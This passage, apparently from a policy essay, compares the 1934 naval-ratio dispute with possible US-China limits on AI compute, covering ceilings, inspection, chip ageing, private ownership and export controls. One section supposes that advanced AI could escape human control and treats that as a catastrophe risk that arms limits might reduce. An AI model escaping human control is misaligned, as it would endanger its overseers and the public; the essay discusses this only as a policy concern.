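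| Equal ceiling at the American level | 12.3 | 12.3 | Keeps all | May add 10.6 | 24.6 |
| Equal ceiling midway | 7.0 | 7.0 | Switches off 5.3 | May add 5.3 | 14.0 |
| Equal ceiling at the Chinese level | 1.7 | 1.7 | Switches off 10.6 | Keeps all | 3.4 |

The 5:3 ratio would allow China slightly more compute than the midway ceiling, but only the ceiling would make it America's equal. A Chinese government that mainly wanted chips might prefer the ratio, while one that cared about standing or relative power would prefer the ceiling. Japan faced a similar choice in November 1934, when its delegation ruled out a 5-4-4 ratio that could have given it a larger fleet.

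A lower common ceiling would require much deeper cuts from the leader than it would have in 1934. A ceiling midway between the American and Chinese levels would cut American compute by 43 percent, and one at the Chinese level would cut it by 86 percent. A common ceiling at Japan's level would have cut the American capital-ship allowance by 40 percent.

The higher ceilings would allow China to build more compute but would not give it the means to do so. To add 10.6 million H100-equivalents with its own chips, China would need about 14 million Ascend 910Cs. Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

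### Counterparts to the quarrel of 1934

American export rules openly limit the chips China can buy, though no treaty names it as the lesser power in AI. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a January 2026 rule that allows sales, case by case, of chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200, which dates from March 2024. Japan had signed its ratio and received a freeze on American bases in return, whereas China never agreed to the export rules. A freeze on chip stocks would also set a ratio of about seven to one. Negotiators could leave the number out of the text, as the British wanted to do in 1934, but anyone could work it out. An equal cap on training runs would avoid this problem, at least on paper.

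The Japanese navy won influence and larger budgets by opposing the ratio. China's chipmakers are probably the closest equivalent, because they gain customers when American chips stay out of China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Beijing may have withheld approval to protect Huawei, even though this hurt the internet companies, but it may also have been wary of relying on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

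American companies have interests on both sides. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) says Nvidia lobbied to sell China its B30A, a chip with half the performance of the B300 at half the price. AI developers that compete with Chinese laboratories benefit from tighter controls.

No Chinese company has anything like the Japanese navy's constitutional independence. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, one senior official, Ding Xuexiang, runs both China's science and technology commission and the group that directs its semiconductor policy. Beijing could probably impose an agreement on its chipmakers more easily than Hamaguchi imposed one on the navy in 1930. This makes a Chinese promise more credible in one respect, since the people who make it could carry it out, but it does not show that they would want to.

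The Fleet faction also counted on the United States to leave much of its allowance unbuilt. Nobody in Beijing could reasonably expect that now. 何 reports that the United States received 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, more than its share of the total since 2022. A ceiling at the American level would constrain the United States immediately.

The United States has another kind of reserve. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. In an emergency, the government could move some of the chips used elsewhere to training large models, much as Japan converted tenders into aircraft carriers. Reassigning chips would be quicker than converting ships, though not every data centre is suitable for the largest training runs.

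Matsudaira's promise that Japan would not build up to the common limit gave little assurance, because only Japan's finances and shipyards would have enforced it. An equal ceiling for compute would be safer for the leader, at least for a few years. Somala and Bye (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI thinks that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

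Washington could therefore accept equal ceilings in principle and rely on export controls to keep China far below them. The British had wanted something similar from the middle course but had no way to hold Japan to the lower figure. China would see as easily as Japan did that the equality was only nominal. It would probably ask for chips, or the machines to make them, before it accepted such an offer as equal.

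That request could become the basis of a side bargain like the non-fortification clause. Offering H200s is less promising than forgoing bases that Congress was unlikely to pay for, because the chips are still useful to the United States and Beijing has hesitated to take them in large numbers. Chipmaking equipment would interest China much more, but Washington could not easily take it back if a compute treaty collapsed. When the non-fortification clause lapsed, by contrast, Guam was still unfortified and the United States was free to start building there.

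### Few ships, millions of chips

After 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan were allowed 39 capital ships between them, and foreign attachés could watch many of them enter and leave port. Chips are harder to count. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye estimated its compute from satellite images of the cooling equipment on and around its buildings. They converted the cooling capacity into electrical power and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips it probably powered. Their central estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold difference.

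Smaller sites would be even harder to find. Li (2026) reports in *GT Economic Investigates*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese AI cards in Zhengzhou occupies a hall of only about 2,000 square metres. A building of that size would not stand out in a city, though its electricity use might. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, needed as much power as 250,000 households.

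Customs data can also expose hidden shipments. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with smuggling, though it does not show where the servers are now. The naval treaties had no inspectors, but inspectors inside the data centres could resolve much of this uncertainty.

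Lower ceilings reduce compute more, but they also require more accurate inspection. If the United States secretly kept 5 percent of its present compute, it would have about 0.6 million H100-equivalents hidden. That would put it more than a third over an equal ceiling set at the Chinese level, but only 5 percent over one set at the American level. For China, the uncertainty about smuggling alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about three-quarters of its whole allowance under a freeze.

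Age is another difference. The Washington Treaty allowed a navy to replace a capital ship after twenty years. Developers go on using a generation of chips to train leading models for only about four, according to IFP, and newer chips make up most of the stock well before then. If yearly deliveries grow by a factor g, the last year's deliveries make up

1 − 1/g

of everything delivered so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the recent growth at about 2.5 times a year, so roughly 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old.

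At that rate the stock would more than triple in fifteen months, the time from the opening of the London talks in October 1934 to Japan's walkout. Governments negotiating fixed totals would have to keep changing the numbers. Each might also rush to install chips before the freeze took effect. A formula based on shares would last longer than a fixed total, but it would state the inequality openly.

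A limit on the stock would need replacement rules too. If companies could replace each worn-out H100 with one B300, compute would grow two and a half times without adding chips. A limit in H100-equivalents would prevent that but would miss other improvements. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The agent estimate includes memory and communication between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out. Naval designers exploited a similar gap in the definition of tonnage, which excluded fuel.

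### Better algorithms and private owners

If algorithms continue to cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the leader's advantage in chips has a rough equivalent in time. A lead of 7.2 to 1 corresponds to

log 7.2 / log 3 ≈ 1.8 years

of progress in algorithms. China could make up for its shortage of chips if its methods were that far ahead, while an American lead in methods would widen the gap. Methods that both countries use would leave their relative positions alone but make every permitted chip more useful. The effect is already visible in prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology.

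Japan tried to make up for having fewer ships by building better ones, which took years and produced two battleships. But a company can adopt a better training method across all its data centres within months, and satellites could not detect the change.

Governments owned the battleships they scrapped in the 1920s, but companies own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and that these figures count chips by owner, not location. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counts towards the American total, and whether chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count towards the Chinese total.

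The cost of switching chips off would fall on these companies first. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 a chip. At that price, the midway ceiling would idle about $185 billion of American equipment. Newer chips give more compute for the money, so the true figure is probably lower, though still large. Switching chips off would also affect ordinary services, because the same companies use AI chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. Scrapping a battleship put shipyard workers and sailors out of work but did not interrupt other businesses.

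One practical argument for limiting training runs instead of national chip stocks is that most companies could keep their equipment in use and Washington would not have to divide a national quota among competitors. A training cap would, however, preserve the American lead in total chips.

### A trailing side already under limits

No naval measure restricted Japan's shipyards. When the treaties lapsed, Japan could build whatever its steel and money allowed. China could leave a compute treaty and still be unable to buy the best chips. It would therefore gain less by leaving, and its threat to leave would give it less bargaining power than Japan had in 1934.

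The controls allow exceptions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department licensed the sale of these Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, though the records mark them as not shipped. If the chips were delivered and each was worth about one H100-equivalent, they would increase China's total by roughly half, and the American lead would be nearly five to one.

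Kato Tomosaburo's argument that Japan should accept an unequal limit to avoid an open race is in some ways stronger for China today. China's share of compute is much smaller than Japan's share of naval tonnage was, and American companies are taking most of the new chips. A freeze at seven to one would be humiliating, but it might leave China with a larger share than several more years of competition would.

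Chinese leaders could reasonably disagree if they expect their chip industry to catch up. The Fleet faction's forecast of American shipbuilding was bad, but a forecast of China catching up could still be right. China's industrial position is far stronger than Japan's was in the 1930s. For example, it has abundant electricity, and Cottier and Bye note that Huawei is drawing on this to build data centres.

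### Danger from the systems themselves

A battleship threatened foreign ships and ports, but a larger one was no harder for its own navy to control. If advanced AI could escape human control, a country's own compute could endanger it along with everyone else, so the country with the most compute might gain from a limit even if it weakened that country's relative position.

Let L be the value of the advantage the leader gives up, D the loss in a catastrophe, and Δ the reduction in its probability. The leader should accept the limit when

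ΔD > L.

Suppose the leader values its advantage at 20 and avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000. Giving up the advantage would be justified if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. Britain and the United States would have gained nothing comparable by giving up their ratio. They could have saved money and might have avoided a war with Japan, but equal fleets might also have made it easier for Japan to start one.

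Equal ceilings do not reduce this danger on their own. A ceiling at the American level would satisfy a Chinese demand for parity without requiring the United States to give up any chips, but it would allow the two countries' combined compute to rise by about three-quarters. If more compute means more risk, the most politically acceptable offer would do the most harm. A ceiling at the Chinese level would cut combined compute by about three-quarters, but it would be by far the hardest for Washington to accept. If the danger comes mainly from the largest training runs, a cap on those runs matters more than either ceiling.

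The two governments would also have to roughly agree on the risk. A leader who thinks Δ is close to zero will see an equal ceiling much as Hull did, as a transfer of power to a rival. Status would then be only part of the disagreement, so a formula recognising China as an equal would not resolve it.

### The case for refusing parity

The naval episode also supports a much less accommodating policy. Japan had already seized Manchuria when it asked for equal ceilings, and within three years it went to war across China. Britain and the United States therefore had good reason to think parity would help Japan expand, and the naval race that followed their refusal left Japan weaker relative to the United States.

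Some Americans draw similar conclusions about China without citing the naval case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to compute so that democracies can "lock in" their lead by 2028. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. On this view, equal ceilings would give up the American advantage just as it is growing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, but that does not make the strategic argument wrong.

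The strength of this argument depends on how closely China's aims resemble Japan's. Japan's record in Manchuria counted against its demand for parity because the disputed ships would have protected its conquests. To make the same case today, opponents of parity would need evidence of what China would do with more compute, especially against Taiwan, and American superiority in chips is not evidence of that.

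Superiority at sea also failed to keep the peace. Japan attacked in December 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off its oil and it expected to be much weaker later. Like that embargo, export controls on chips deny a rival something it cannot yet make for itself. But the pressure is much less acute, because a shortage of advanced chips would not immobilise China's navy within a couple of years. China also has less to gain by seizing the source. Japan could hope to capture and pump the oil wells of the Dutch East Indies, but Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of semiconductors.
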